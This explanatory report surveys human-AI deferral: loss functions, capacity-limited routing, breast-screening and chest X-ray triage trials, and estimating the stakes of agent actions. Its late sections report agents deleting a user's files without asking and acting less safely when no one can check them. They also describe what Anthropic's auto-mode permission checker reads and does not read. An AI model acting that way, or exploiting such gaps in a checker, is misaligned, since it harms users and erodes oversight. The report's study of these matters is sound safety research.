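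The researchers also considered planners who count an algorithm's error as worse than a doctor's. Even with a very heavy penalty for the algorithm's errors, these planners could still automate some readings if the algorithm made no errors on an identifiable group of images. Ranking the images by uncertainty produced an error-free group containing 35% of them, and ranking by the trained predictors produced one containing 44%. These figures are optimistic because the researchers chose the cut-off using the same images on which they counted the errors.

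### The learning-to-defer loss

Raghu and colleagues trained the algorithm first and then decided where to use it. *Learning to defer* trains the AI and the router together. Madras and colleagues treat the human as a fixed decision-maker whose past answers are available. For each case the router sets a switch *s*, which is 0 if the AI decides and 1 if the human does. Training minimises the loss of the whole system:

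system loss = average of [(1 − *s*) × AI's loss + *s* × human's loss]

Madras and colleagues prove that if the human's loss is the same on every case, the deferral problem becomes Chow's problem, in which abstaining carries a fixed penalty. A confidence threshold is therefore the right rule when the human is equally reliable on every case.

If every error counts as 1, the best rule follows directly. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, state it as follows: the AI picks its most probable answer, and the router defers when

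probability that the AI's best answer is right ≤ probability that the human is right

Both probabilities are for the case at hand, given the information the AI has about it. The loss can also include a penalty for asking the human and weight some errors more heavily than others, but most of the theory and experiments count errors equally. The rule then doesn't account for the stakes, and neither does a confidence threshold.

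Training the AI and the deferral rule together lets the AI specialise. Mozannar and Sontag describe data with two groups of cases, in which the human is always right about the larger group. If the AI can only separate two answers with a straight line, a line fitted to all of the cases is likely to separate them badly in both groups. If the AI can ignore the cases the human will handle, it can fit the smaller group well. Comparing the confidence of two separately trained models cannot produce this result, because the AI has already been fitted to all of the cases.

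*Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the drawbacks of this specialisation with a team that looks for fraudulent purchases. Analysts often use the model's fraud score when they judge a case, but a model that has specialised in the cases it keeps gives them a useless score on the cases it defers. The model also cannot take over the analysts' work if they are temporarily unavailable.

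### "Defer" as an extra answer

Mozannar and Sontag's training method needs only a small change to an ordinary classifier. If a model sorts invoices into ten tax categories, they add an eleventh output, "defer". The network turns its eleven scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and the router defers if the eleventh is at least as high as each of the others. The training loss for one invoice is

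loss = −log P(true category) − [1 if the human was right, otherwise 0] × log P(defer)

The first term of the loss always trains the network to predict the true category, as usual. The second term rewards probability on "defer" and applies only when the human categorized the invoice correctly.

With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, this leads the router to defer when the human is more likely to be right than the AI. Let *H* be the probability that the human is right and *A* the probability that the AI's best answer is. The network gives the best answer a probability of *A* ÷ (1 + *H*) and "defer" a probability of *H* ÷ (1 + *H*), so "defer" scores higher whenever *H* is larger than *A*. For the task where the AI is right 90% of the time and the clerk 95%, the two outputs are 46% and 49%, so the router defers. If the AI is right 70% of the time and the clerk 60%, they are 44% and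 38%, so the AI answers.

Mozannar and Sontag also allow the first term to be weighted for invoices the human got right. Lowering that weight makes the network concentrate on invoices the human got wrong.

### When training misses a perfect division

The number of errors changes in jumps as a network's parameters change, so the usual training methods, which need smooth changes, cannot minimise it directly. Researchers instead minimise a smoother substitute, called a surrogate loss, such as the formula above. A surrogate is *consistent* if minimising it also minimises the number of errors. Mozannar and Sontag proved that theirs is consistent and that several earlier ones were not.

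However, the proof assumes that training can choose among all possible functions, and a real model can represent only some of them. In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) showed that this limit matters, using generated data in which one flat boundary separated the cases where the human was always right from the rest, and a second separated the two possible answers among the rest. A linear router paired with a linear classifier could therefore make no errors. Six existing methods, including Mozannar and Sontag's loss and the confidence comparison of Raghu and colleagues, failed to get close to zero error even as the researchers added training data.

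The fault lies partly in the surrogate. Suppose the human is right about a case and the network puts 98% on "defer" and 1% on the true answer. The system will get this case right, so there is nothing to fix. The 2020 loss is nevertheless −log(0.01) − log(0.98), or about 4.6. It would fall to 1.4 if the network split its probability evenly between the two, so training keeps pulling the classifier toward cases it will never have to decide. Mozannar and colleagues instead add the two probabilities before taking the logarithm:

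loss = −2 × log(P(true answer) + [1 if the human was right, otherwise 0] × P(defer))

For the same case, this gives 0.02. The new loss is *realizable-consistent*, meaning that if the family of models contains a pair that makes no errors, minimising the loss finds one.

That guarantee applies at the minimum of the loss, which training may not reach. The loss of Madras and colleagues has the same guarantee but is hard to minimise in practice, and it was among the six that failed. Mozannar and colleagues also proved that no efficient algorithm can always find a linear pair with an error rate even slightly below 50%, even when a perfect pair exists. The proof assumes that NP and RP, two classes of computational problem, are different, as most researchers believe.

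The new loss and an exact solver both nearly eliminated errors on the artificial data, but the solver works only on problems up to a moderate size. On a noisier set with 1,000 training examples, where the best achievable error was 7.5%, the solver reached 11.2%, the new loss 17.8% and the best earlier method 21.4%. On real data, the new loss performed about as well as the best earlier method for each task. The failure therefore seems most serious for simple models, which developers may have to use because data on human decisions is scarce.

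Mozannar and colleagues could not determine whether their loss was also consistent in the original sense, which covers cases where no perfect pair exists. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024) proved that it is in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*. They also built a wider family of losses, some of which keep both guarantees when the cost of deferring varies from case to case, for example because one expert charges more. Every error by the AI still counts equally, as 1. The two guarantees together also don't settle what happens in the usual situation, where a limited model has no perfect solution to find. Montreuil (2026) lists this as an open problem in *Towards Robust Human–AI Decision-Making via Learning-to-Defer*.

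### Information that only the human has

People often outperform an AI because they know something it doesn't. For example, a doctor may have talked to the patient. The router usually lacks that information too. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, prove that this missing information can cause losses that no amount of training removes.

Suppose the AI is right on 80% of cases that look alike in the records. The doctor is right on 95% of them when the patient has mentioned a telling symptom that the records omit, and on 55% otherwise. If the two situations are equally common, the doctor averages 75%, so the best rule based on the records gives every case to the AI and gets 80% right. A rule that also used the symptom would send half of the cases to the doctor and get 87.5% right. This loss of accuracy disappears only if the hidden information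 never changes whether the AI or the doctor is more accurate.

Even without hidden information, the router's estimates must be fine-grained enough to separate cases where the human is better from cases where the AI is. Nalisnick and colleagues point out that this gets harder as the human's expertise becomes more specific. A router that tracked that expertise perfectly might contain so much of the expert's knowledge that the expert would no longer be needed.

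Choosing only one decision-maker can also lose accuracy, because it leaves out what the other knows. In *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025), Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues construct a task with four possible diagnoses. The AI knows the patient's vital signs and the doctor knows the medical history. Either one narrows the diagnoses to two, so the AI and the doctor are each right half of the time, and so is any router that picks between them. A model given both pieces of information would always be right. Pugnana and colleagues therefore train a router that decides when to ask for the human's input, which can be an observation instead of a verdict, and a second model that uses it. In their experiments, this beat ordinary deferral when the human supplied richer information than a single answer.

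### The data that deferral needs

To learn when a human does better than the AI, a router needs the human's answers on the training cases. Those answers are expensive to collect, and normal operations don't produce a representative set. In the fraud team that Leitão and colleagues describe, analysts might review only the 5% of purchases the model finds most difficult, which leaves the firm with no human answers for the other 95%. Filling the gaps by modelling the analysts' behaviour is unreliable, because the purchases they reviewed differ systematically from the rest. A firm that already uses a confidence threshold therefore can't train a learning-to-defer system on its review records alone.

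The method also needs correct labels that don't depend on the human whose skill it is measuring. For chest X-rays, Mozannar and colleagues suggest taking the label from a consensus of at least three radiologists and the human's answer from another who had no part in it. But for hate speech and chest X-rays, their own benchmark uses the annotators' consensus as the label and draws one of the same annotations at random as the human's answer, which can inflate the human's apparent accuracy. If three people labelled yes-or-no cases by tossing coins, a randomly chosen one would agree with the majority 75% of the time.

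Sometimes the correct label is never known. If a firm declines a purchase, it cannot find out whether the purchase was fraudulent, so it cannot score the analyst who declined it. *Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts* (2024) offers a method that trains on several imperfect human labels without any verified labels, but it still needs people to label the cases.

Recent work has reduced the number of human answers required. *Probabilistic Learning to Defer* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2025) estimates the missing ones. Its method uses current models of the experts to infer how each would probably have answered and who was most likely to be right, retrains the models on the completed data, and repeats both steps. In tests with as much as 70% of each expert's answers removed, the method matched or beat earlier ones. However, the researchers removed answers at random, and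 random gaps are easier to correct for than the selective gaps in the fraud example.

*Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) chooses which expert to ask about each training case, and with what probability. It needed at most one expert's answer per case and was about as accurate as training on every expert's answers. This suits a firm that can commission new answers, including on cases the AI would normally handle alone. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) decides when to defer without training a router. It uses conformal prediction, which is related to the calibration methods used for confidence thresholds.

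Finally, the people have to stay as accurate as they were when the router was trained. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) tests a router that models changes in an expert's accuracy over time. When the expert's accuracy followed the same pattern in use as in training, this router was 0.9 to 3.0 percentage points more accurate than one without such a model, even with no feedback on the expert's recent answers. Feedback helped more when the expert departed from the pattern, but it added at most about 0.6 points during a temporary 15-point drop in accuracy.

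### Limits on how many cases each person can take

The basic rule considers one case at a time, so if one analyst is better than everyone else on every kind of case, it sends that analyst every case. Leitão and colleagues note that such an analyst should get the cases where others are most likely to err. Overloading an expert is also dangerous. Nguyen and colleagues cite a radiologist who missed a diagnosis on a day with 162 cases, when the average was 50. Their method lets a manager set a minimum and a maximum share of the work for each expert and for the AI, and applies those limits during training.

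Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, derive the best rule when each agent, human or AI, must handle a fixed share of the tasks. Each agent gets a "shadow price", λ, that reflects how scarce its capacity is. The router gives each task to the agent with the highest value of

expected accuracy on this task − λ

Suppose a human's accuracy minus the AI's is +15, +8, +3, −2 and −10 percentage points on five equally common kinds of task. With no limit on the human's workload, the human should take the first three kinds. If the human can take only a fifth of the tasks, the router should defer only the first kind. Subtracting between 8 and 15 points from the human's accuracy, and nothing from the AI's, before comparing them produces that result. Overall accuracy is then 3 points higher than if the AI did everything. Giving the human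 a random fifth of the tasks would add less than 0.6 points.

With two agents, this means ranking tasks by how much better the human would do than the AI, then giving the human the top-ranked tasks until their share is full. Raghu and colleagues' triage score ranks cases in the same way. But Wu and colleagues treat each share as a target to meet, so a human with a 20% share receives a fifth of the tasks even if the AI is better at all of them. A firm that regards 20% as a ceiling should leave some of that capacity unused when the AI would do better.

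In practice, tasks arrive one at a time, and the router has to learn which agents are good at which tasks. Wu and colleagues keep a counter for each agent, which rises when the agent receives a task and falls when it doesn't. The counter lowers the agent's score and so serves as an estimate of the shadow price. It also ensures that every agent keeps getting some tasks, so the router keeps learning about each agent.

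When two AI classifiers trained at different hospitals each took half of a set of medical images, the method's average error rate was about 23%, lower than with random assignment. An optimistic benchmark, which learned each classifier's strengths from the test images and had no capacity limits, reached 16%. The method also beat random assignment when a person and an AI shared the work of classifying noisy photographs. Waiting to assign tasks in batches of 100 improved results slightly on banking data, because the router could compare the tasks in each batch, but it delayed decisions.

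These experiments reveal the correct answer immediately after each decision. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a system that uses a language model and learns the right answer only for the questions it defers, and only after they have waited in an expert's queue. When the queue is longer, the router bases its next decision on older information.

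## Results from medical images and training labels

Most experiments on deferral replay stored cases, but in breast screening, researchers have run routers on scans from tens of thousands of women as they came in. Routing is appealing there because radiologists spend nearly all their reading time on normal scans. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* puts the share of screening mammograms without cancer at over 99%. In some European programmes, two radiologists read each scan independently, which doubles the work.

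### Mammograms that no radiologist reads

OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes the AITIC trial in Córdoba, Spain, which tested a router that removes radiologists from low-risk scans. Between March 2022 and January 2024, a commercial AI system called Transpara scored the examinations of 31,301 women aged 50 to 71 for risk, from 1 to 10. Under the AI strategy, scores of 1 to 7 counted as normal without a radiologist's reading, and two radiologists read the rest with the AI's help. Every examination also went through ordinary double reading without AI, so the trial compares the two strategies on the same women.

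| | Ordinary double reading | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations no radiologist read | 0 | 19,917 (63.6%) |
| Readings by radiologists | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Women recalled for further tests | 4.8% | 5.5% |

The two strategies together found 252 cancers, and the AI strategy missed 24 of them. The router had cleared 11 of those. Radiologists had read the other 13, with AI support, and decided not to recall the women.

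The 19,917 cleared examinations included 11 cancers, a selective risk of about 1 in 1,800. If the same number had been cleared at random, about 1 in 124 would have contained a known cancer, so using the score to choose them lowered the risk roughly fifteenfold.

The router cut radiologists' work by 64%, but clearing scans cannot find cancers. Radiologists found the 30 additional cancers in scans they read with AI support, which the comparison group lacked. The shorter list may also have made them more attentive. A better test of the router would compare it with AI-supported reading of every scan. By that comparison, it would save 39,834 readings and miss at most 11 of the known cancers, or about one for every 3,600 readings saved. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how the hospital uses the time.

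The AI strategy also recalled about 220 more women and found a net 30 more cancers. The relative increase in recalls was 14.8%, above the trial's limit of 5%. OncoDaily reports that the strategy failed its non-inferiority test on recalls. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports that it passed, which is hard to reconcile with the 5% limit. Not every extra detection is a clear benefit, because the AI strategy found 10% more invasive cancers but 35% more carcinomas in situ, early growths that do not always become dangerous.

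Nine of the 11 cleared cancers were in tomosynthesis examinations, which build up a three-dimensional image of the breast, although fewer than half of the cleared examinations were of this type. That is roughly one cancer per 1,000 cleared tomosynthesis examinations, compared with one per 5,400 cleared ordinary mammograms. The counts are too small to measure the difference precisely, but a hospital that uses tomosynthesis should not rely on the overall figure. Results look better in a Norwegian study of 30,724 stored tomosynthesis examinations, which Yao and Chae (2026) describe in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*. AI triage there could have cut reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 5.6% for all examinations in Córdoba.

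All these counts leave out cancers that ordinary reading also missed. Some of these later appear as *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round. AITIC could not compare interval cancers between its strategies because every woman had both. Even a complete count would need careful interpretation, since some interval cancers were not visible at screening. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed the scans of 46 women with interval cancers and judged 41% to be true negatives. The AI flagged the right place in 35%.

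### What a higher threshold adds

AITIC tested one cut-off. *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* estimates the effects of several cut-offs, using 99,489 past examinations from Norway's screening programme in which radiologists had found 688 cancers. The last two rows use a more permissive cut-off for women with dense breast tissue.

| Examinations the AI would clear | Share cleared | Known cancers cleared |
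|---|---|---|
| Scores 1–5 | 55.4% | 15 (2.2%) |
| Scores 1–7 | 70.8% | 21 (3.1%) |
| Scores 1–7, and 8–9 in the densest of four groups | 72.1% | 23 (3.3%) |
| Scores 1–7, and 8–9 in the two densest groups | 77.0% | 33 (4.8%) |

The four options look similar on average, and even in the last row only about one cleared examination in 2,300 contains a known cancer. The rates differ much more among the examinations added at each step. Going from scores of 1–5 to 1–7 clears another 15,297 examinations and six more cancers, or one in about 2,550. Going from the third row to the fourth clears another 4,904 examinations and ten more cancers, or one in 490. A programme that would accept one in 2,000 should therefore stop well before the last row, even though the average there is within its limit.

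### One reader or two

The best data on what happens to patients come from Sweden's MASAI trial, in which scores from the AI system Transpara determined how many radiologists would read each mammogram. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains that mammograms scoring 1 to 9 went to one reader and those scoring 10 went to two. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the readers. Coverage was zero because a person still checked every result.

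Most of the saving came from dropping the second reader from most examinations. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90% of examinations went to a single reader. That means 110 readings for every 100 women instead of 200, a reduction of 45%, which is close to the 44% the trial measured.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading, and all of them had completed two years of follow-up by December 2025.

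| | AI-supported | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening caught) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women not recalled) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents the result as 12% fewer interval cancers, 82 against 93. The difference could easily be chance. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial did establish that the rate is unlikely to be more than 20% higher, the limit its designers had set. The evidence for a gain in sensitivity is stronger, with a p-value of 0.031.

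MASAI therefore supports using AI to drop the second reader, at least in conditions like Sweden's, but not to drop both readers. In comments published by the cancer news site ecancer, Gommers likewise says the method "still requires at least one human radiologist". Ignacio Miranda Gómez, who heads a breast imaging unit in Barcelona, lists further limits in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026). The trial covered one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and its radiologists had moderate to high experience. A less experienced single reader might catch fewer of the cancers that the AI scores low.

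AITIC and MASAI both used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared version 1.7 with version 2.1 on Norwegian scans. The share of screen-detected cancers with a score of 10 rose from 87.1% to 93.5% with the newer version, while the share of interval cancers with that score stayed at about 45%. Under MASAI's rule, the upgrade would send more of the cancers that radiologists already find to two readers, but hardly any more of those they miss.

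In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, one radiologist plus AI found at least as many cancers as two radiologists, and AI alone was also non-inferior. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pools that trial with MASAI and a Korean study, but advises readers not to use the pooled figure because the studies addressed different questions. That advice is sensible, because replacing a reader, assisting a reader and clearing a scan are separate decisions, and one can fail even if the others work.

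The use of AI to report on scans without a radiologist's review is growing faster than the data on outcomes. Blake (2026), in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*, reports that the company Vara received European certification in September 2026 for AI to report on normal breast-screening examinations without direct review by a radiologist. More evidence on AI in screening will come from a £10 million programme involving nearly 700,000 women over three years, described in CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

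### Chest X-rays and the base rate

Autonomous reporting reached chest X-rays earlier. ChestLink, made by Oxipit, looks for films with no abnormality. When its confidence is high enough, it reports the film as normal, and no radiologist reads the report. Every other film goes to a radiologist. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, note that ChestLink was the first such system to receive a Class IIb CE mark, the certificate it needs for sale in Europe.

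The published accuracy figures come from stored films. In a study of 1,529 patients at four hospitals in the Copenhagen region, specialist radiologists judged 429 films normal, and ChestLink cleared 120 of those, according to AuntMinnie, a radiology news site. It flagged 99.1% of the 1,100 abnormal films and so cleared about ten. Oxipit reports that in a second study, of 9,579 films from Finnish primary care, ChestLink flagged 99.8% of abnormal films and cleared 36.4% of normal ones. *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device* (Kumar, Patel and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of a different product on 522 films. The coverage and selective risk below are calculated from those results.

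| | Copenhagen | Finland | Kumar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of films that were abnormal | 72% | 52% | 12% |
| Coverage | 8.5% | about 18% | 67% |
| Miss rate (abnormal films cleared) | 0.9% | 0.2% | 3.1% |
| Abnormal films among those cleared | about 10 of 130 (8%) | about 10 of 1,700 (0.6%) | 2 of 348 (0.6%) |

ChestLink's miss rate in Copenhagen was less than a third of the other product's, yet a film it cleared was about 13 times as likely to be abnormal. The explanation is the mix of patients. If *a* is the share of films that are abnormal, *m* the miss rate and *s* the share of normal films that the router clears, then

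selective risk = (*a* × *m*) ÷ (*a* × *m* + (1 − *a*) × *s*)

With Copenhagen's figures, this gives a selective risk of about 8%. If the same router, with the same *m* and *s*, were used in a clinic where 10% of films are abnormal, selective risk would fall to about 0.4% and coverage would rise to 25%. A buyer who knows only that a product is "99% sensitive" can't tell which of these results to expect.

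Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports* compares ChestLink with the radiologists' original reports in the Copenhagen study. This comparison needs some care, because ChestLink reached its sensitivity by withholding a normal report from 72% of the normal films too. A radiologist who called that many healthy people abnormal would also miss very little. This is acceptable for routing films, since a false alarm only sends the film to the person who would have read it anyway, but it would be a poor way to make diagnoses.

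Nash and colleagues point out that studies define a "normal" film differently. Some count any chronic change as abnormal, while others allow minor findings that need no action. A stricter definition can turn some of the films that a router clears into misses, even if the software and patients stay the same.

A correct label can also lead to the wrong decision. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss whose X-ray is normal. That patient may still need a CT scan, and a radiologist who had read the referral might recommend one. A router given only the image would clear the X-ray, and this would count as a success in an accuracy study.

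### Learning when the doctor does better

CoDoC, an early medical use of learned deferral, takes the radiologist's accuracy into account, which the cut-offs in Transpara and ChestLink do not. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* in *Nature Medicine*. It works with an existing diagnostic AI and needs only that AI's confidence score, not the image. It learns from past cases with a known diagnosis at which scores clinicians have been more accurate than the AI. It then sends new cases with those scores to a clinician and accepts the AI's answer for the rest.

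On stored mammograms from the UK, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than ordinary double reading at the same rate of missed cancers, and reduced clinicians' workload by 66%. For tuberculosis on chest X-rays, it reduced false positives by 5% to 15%, but with only three of five commercial AI systems, so a deferral rule that works with one system may not work with another. Both results came from simulations that didn't affect any patient's care. AITIC used a cruder rule, but it provides stronger evidence about practice because it applied the rule to women as they arrived for screening.

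### Who labels the training data

AI developers face a similar choice when they train and grade language models. To teach a chatbot which answers people prefer, they collect *preference labels*, which record which of two answers to the same prompt someone thinks is better. These labels train a reward model, which scores the chatbot's answers during training. Labels from people are expensive and uneven in quality, but a language model can produce labels cheaply, with its own biases.

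Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Preferences*, built a router that selects which pairs people should label. The researchers judged the labels by the quality of the reward model trained on them, because preferences often have no independent right answer that would show whether the person or the model was correct, as a deferral rule would require. They took about 10,000 pairs labelled by both people and a language model, and trained reward models on different mixtures of the two sets of labels. A second model learned to predict the quality of each reward model from the features of the pairs assigned to people. The router then picked the mixture with the best predicted result.

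Reward models trained on that mixture scored 7% to 13% higher on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, than those trained only on human labels or only on AI labels. Human labels helped most on prompts of moderate complexity or with moderate safety concerns, so sending the hardest prompts to people would have used some of the labelling budget poorly. However, the router optimises an average score, which can be high even when a few labels are bad on the prompts that matter most.

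Language models also judge which of two chatbots gave the better answer. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) let a model make this judgment only when it is confident enough. To measure confidence, they show the model examples of how different people have labelled answers, have it imitate several such annotators, and check how far the imitations agree. If agreement is too low, the question goes to a stronger and more expensive model. If the strongest model is also not confident enough, the system abstains, and a person could take over. They set the thresholds using human-labelled examples, with a statistical guarantee like those for confidence thresholds.

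When GPT-4 judged every question in a difficult subset of Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on chatbots' answers, it almost never reached 80% agreement with people. The cascade, which sent much of the work to cheaper models, guaranteed more than 80% agreement on the questions it answered, which were almost 80% of the total. The guarantee covers agreement with people, so if voters prefer a fluent but false answer, a judge that picks the same answer counts as correct.

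Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) studied how to verify factual claims in AI output. It used the AI rater's verdict when the AI was confident and the human's when it was not, and this combination was more accurate than either rater alone. Giving the human raters help from an AI improved their accuracy further, but they relied on the AI too much when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence. Showing them only search results and evidence worked better. A person who copies the AI's verdict adds nothing to this kind of routing, because the cases sent to humans are the ones where the AI is least reliable.

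### Sending part of a task to a person

A router can also split a task between an AI and a human. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) do this for peer review, where an expert might spend hours on one scientific paper. They divide a review into ten aspects, such as originality, clarity and the rigour of the evidence. An AI scores all ten, a human scores a few, and a statistical model combines the scores to predict the average rating that reviewers give the paper.

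Which aspects deserve the human's time? One might pick those where the AI and the reviewers disagree most, but that can be wasteful. Suppose the AI always scores clarity two points too high. Subtracting two fixes the problem, and no human needs to look. If the AI gives almost every paper the same score for originality, while reviewers' scores range widely, no correction can recover what the reviewers know. For a single aspect, Tan and colleagues show that, in a linear model,

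value of asking = (effect on the final rating)² × variation in human scores that the AI's scores do not explain

If originality has an effect of 2 and unexplained variation of 0.05, asking about it is worth 0.2. Asking about an aspect with twice the variation but half the effect is worth 0.1.

The researchers tested the rule on up to 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. With human scores for three of the ten aspects, the predictions' average error was within 0.013 points of what it was with human scores for all ten. A language model had extracted the human scores from existing human reviews, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that this probably makes the errors look smaller than they would be in use. The rule chose the same three aspects for every paper, so the gain on this data came from a good fixed division of labour and did not require deciding paper by paper.

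### How far the results carry to agents

Routing has worked best so far on tasks that repeat. AITIC's router performed the same task on every scan it cleared, so 11 cancers in 19,917 scans is a meaningful rate. An agent, by contrast, might edit a file, email a supplier and change a server setting in one afternoon. An average error rate across those actions is a poor guide to any one of them, and few organisations have thousands of examples of each action from which to calculate separate rates.

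Medicine also has outcomes that someone can check. A biopsy can settle whether a suspicious area is cancer, and cancer registries can pick up many of the cases that screening missed. MASAI still needed three years to complete its follow-up after enrolling its last participants in December 2022. An agent's mistake may have no later diagnosis to reveal it. For example, the owner of a folder might never find out that an agent gave a stranger access to it.

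A known base rate can also give a rough warning that the router is missing cases. If a screening programme normally finds six cancers per 1,000 women and suddenly finds three, its staff have reason to suspect the router even before anyone checks a cleared scan. A firm rarely knows what share of its agent's actions should be stopped, and that share changes with the user, the assignment and whether an attacker has planted instructions in something the agent reads. The same miss rate can therefore mean very different risks, as the chest X-ray figures show.

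A mammogram doesn't change in response to the router's decision, but an agent's next actions do, because a blocked agent looks for another way to finish its task. Two actions that are each harmless can also do damage together, whereas one woman's scan has no effect on another's.

The medical results are therefore most relevant to agents with narrow, repetitive jobs, such as matching invoices to orders or sorting support requests. For open-ended work, the trial design is more useful than the numbers. A firm could copy AITIC's design by having people review every action for a while, recording which actions the router would have cleared, and counting the problems reviewers found in those. It would still need to weigh how serious each problem was, because a wrongly cleared command might delete a temporary file or every customer's records, whereas a wrongly cleared mammogram endangers one patient.

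## Estimating the stakes before a task is done

Confidence scores and deferral rules estimate how likely an error is. Routing a task also requires an estimate, before the agent acts, of how much harm an error would do. This harm is c in the earlier rule, under which review is worthwhile when q × p × c > r.

Although the rule uses only the product of p and c, a single risk score from a model can hide large differences in expected loss. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) includes a rubric for giving agents' tool calls such a score. The grader picks one label based on how likely and how severe the bad outcomes are, and "likely mild risk" and "possible severe risk" both score 1. Suppose the first is a 30% chance of losing $100 and the second a 1% chance of losing $1 million. The expected losses are $30 and $10,000, but a router that received only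 the score would treat them the same.

Estimating p, the probability of an error, and c, the damage it would do, also takes different evidence. An AI's confidence, or its record on similar tasks, helps to estimate p, while c depends on facts such as who can read a file and whether a backup exists. An agent may be right to be confident in the command it has written but misjudge c because it has mistaken the live database for a test copy. A better model lowers p, while a backup lowers c.

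### Severity, reach and reversibility

Stakes have three parts. *Severity* is how bad the harm is for each person, record or system affected. *Reach* is how many of them the action can affect, which engineers call its "blast radius". *Reversibility* is whether anyone can restore the earlier state, who can do it and how long it stays possible.

Nagaraj and Lee, two Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, combine the three in a formula adapted from the one banks use for expected credit losses. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), they write:

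- expected harm = chance of a harmful action × severity × reach
- severity = size of the harm × (1 − recoverability)
- recoverability = chance of noticing in time × chance of repairing the damage once noticed

Suppose an agent might overwrite 5,000 customer addresses, and each one that stays wrong costs the firm $20. If there is a 90% chance that someone notices before the backup expires and an 80% chance that the repair then works, recoverability is 72%. The stakes are 5,000 × $20 × 0.28 = $28,000. If nobody monitors the addresses and the chance of noticing falls to 30%, the stakes rise to $76,000, even with the same backup.

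Multiplying separate averages can still underestimate the expected loss, because the factors tend to rise together. An attacker who hijacks an agent makes harmful actions more likely, hides the evidence and uses permissions that the agent doesn't normally use. In a simulation with invented parameters, Nagaraj and Lee found that multiplying the averages gave an expected financial loss of $838 per session, while the true average was $1,775. A router designed to be cautious should therefore measure reach by everything the agent has permission to touch, even if the agent rarely uses most of those permissions.

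An agent may not be able to estimate the stakes itself. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a test in which Gemini 3 Flash received an instruction that began with archiving one file and ended with deleting everything in a documents folder. The model carried it out without asking and deleted the archive it had just made.

Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) ran a more systematic test in *AURA-Eval*. They took 157 recorded agent tasks and changed one feature at a time, such as how many people an action affects, how vulnerable those people are or how many other systems depend on what it changes. They then asked 20 models for the next action. The leading models in the test acted unsafely in 27% to 40% of cases when the request could not be carried out safely as worded, compared with 5% to 7% when it could.

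Removing oversight was the most worrying change for a router's designer. When nobody could check the action before it took effect, 45 of 86 previously safe responses became unsafe, compared with 14 of 78 when the action affected more people or systems. In one case, models that had held back from sending customers' personal data outside the company sent it once the user had approved the sharing in advance and gone offline. The advance approval complicates that example, but the data was just as sensitive. Language models judged which actions were safe, and they agreed with people on 79% of a sample, so the exact rates are uncertain. Still, the result suggests that an agent may be less careful when a router lets it work alone.

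### When a push becomes a leak

Even a careful judge can't tell the stakes of a command from its text. The command "git push origin main" uploads a developer's latest changes to a repository's main branch, and it is the same whether the repository is private or public. If an automated system releases whatever reaches that branch, the push may also change a product that customers are using.

Anthropic's configuration guide for auto mode shows how hard it can be to obtain the facts needed to estimate a task's stakes. The permission checker treats a repository as private unless its host and name suggest otherwise or the checker has read evidence that it is public. The checker reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the commands' output, so if the agent looks up whether the repository is public, the checker doesn't see the result. It would see a message from the user saying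 that the repository is public.

The checker considers what a push contains as well as where it goes. A private repository is an acceptable place for confidential code, but the checker still blocks a push there if it contains passwords or other secrets. It also checks for changes that would send secrets elsewhere when an automated build runs them.

A command's rating can change without any change in what the command does. An earlier version of the rules, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, blocked pushes to a repository's main branch because they bypass review by colleagues. The current defaults allow them. Either rule may suit a particular team, but the difference reflects a decision about how much risk is acceptable.

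### What makes a setting low-stakes

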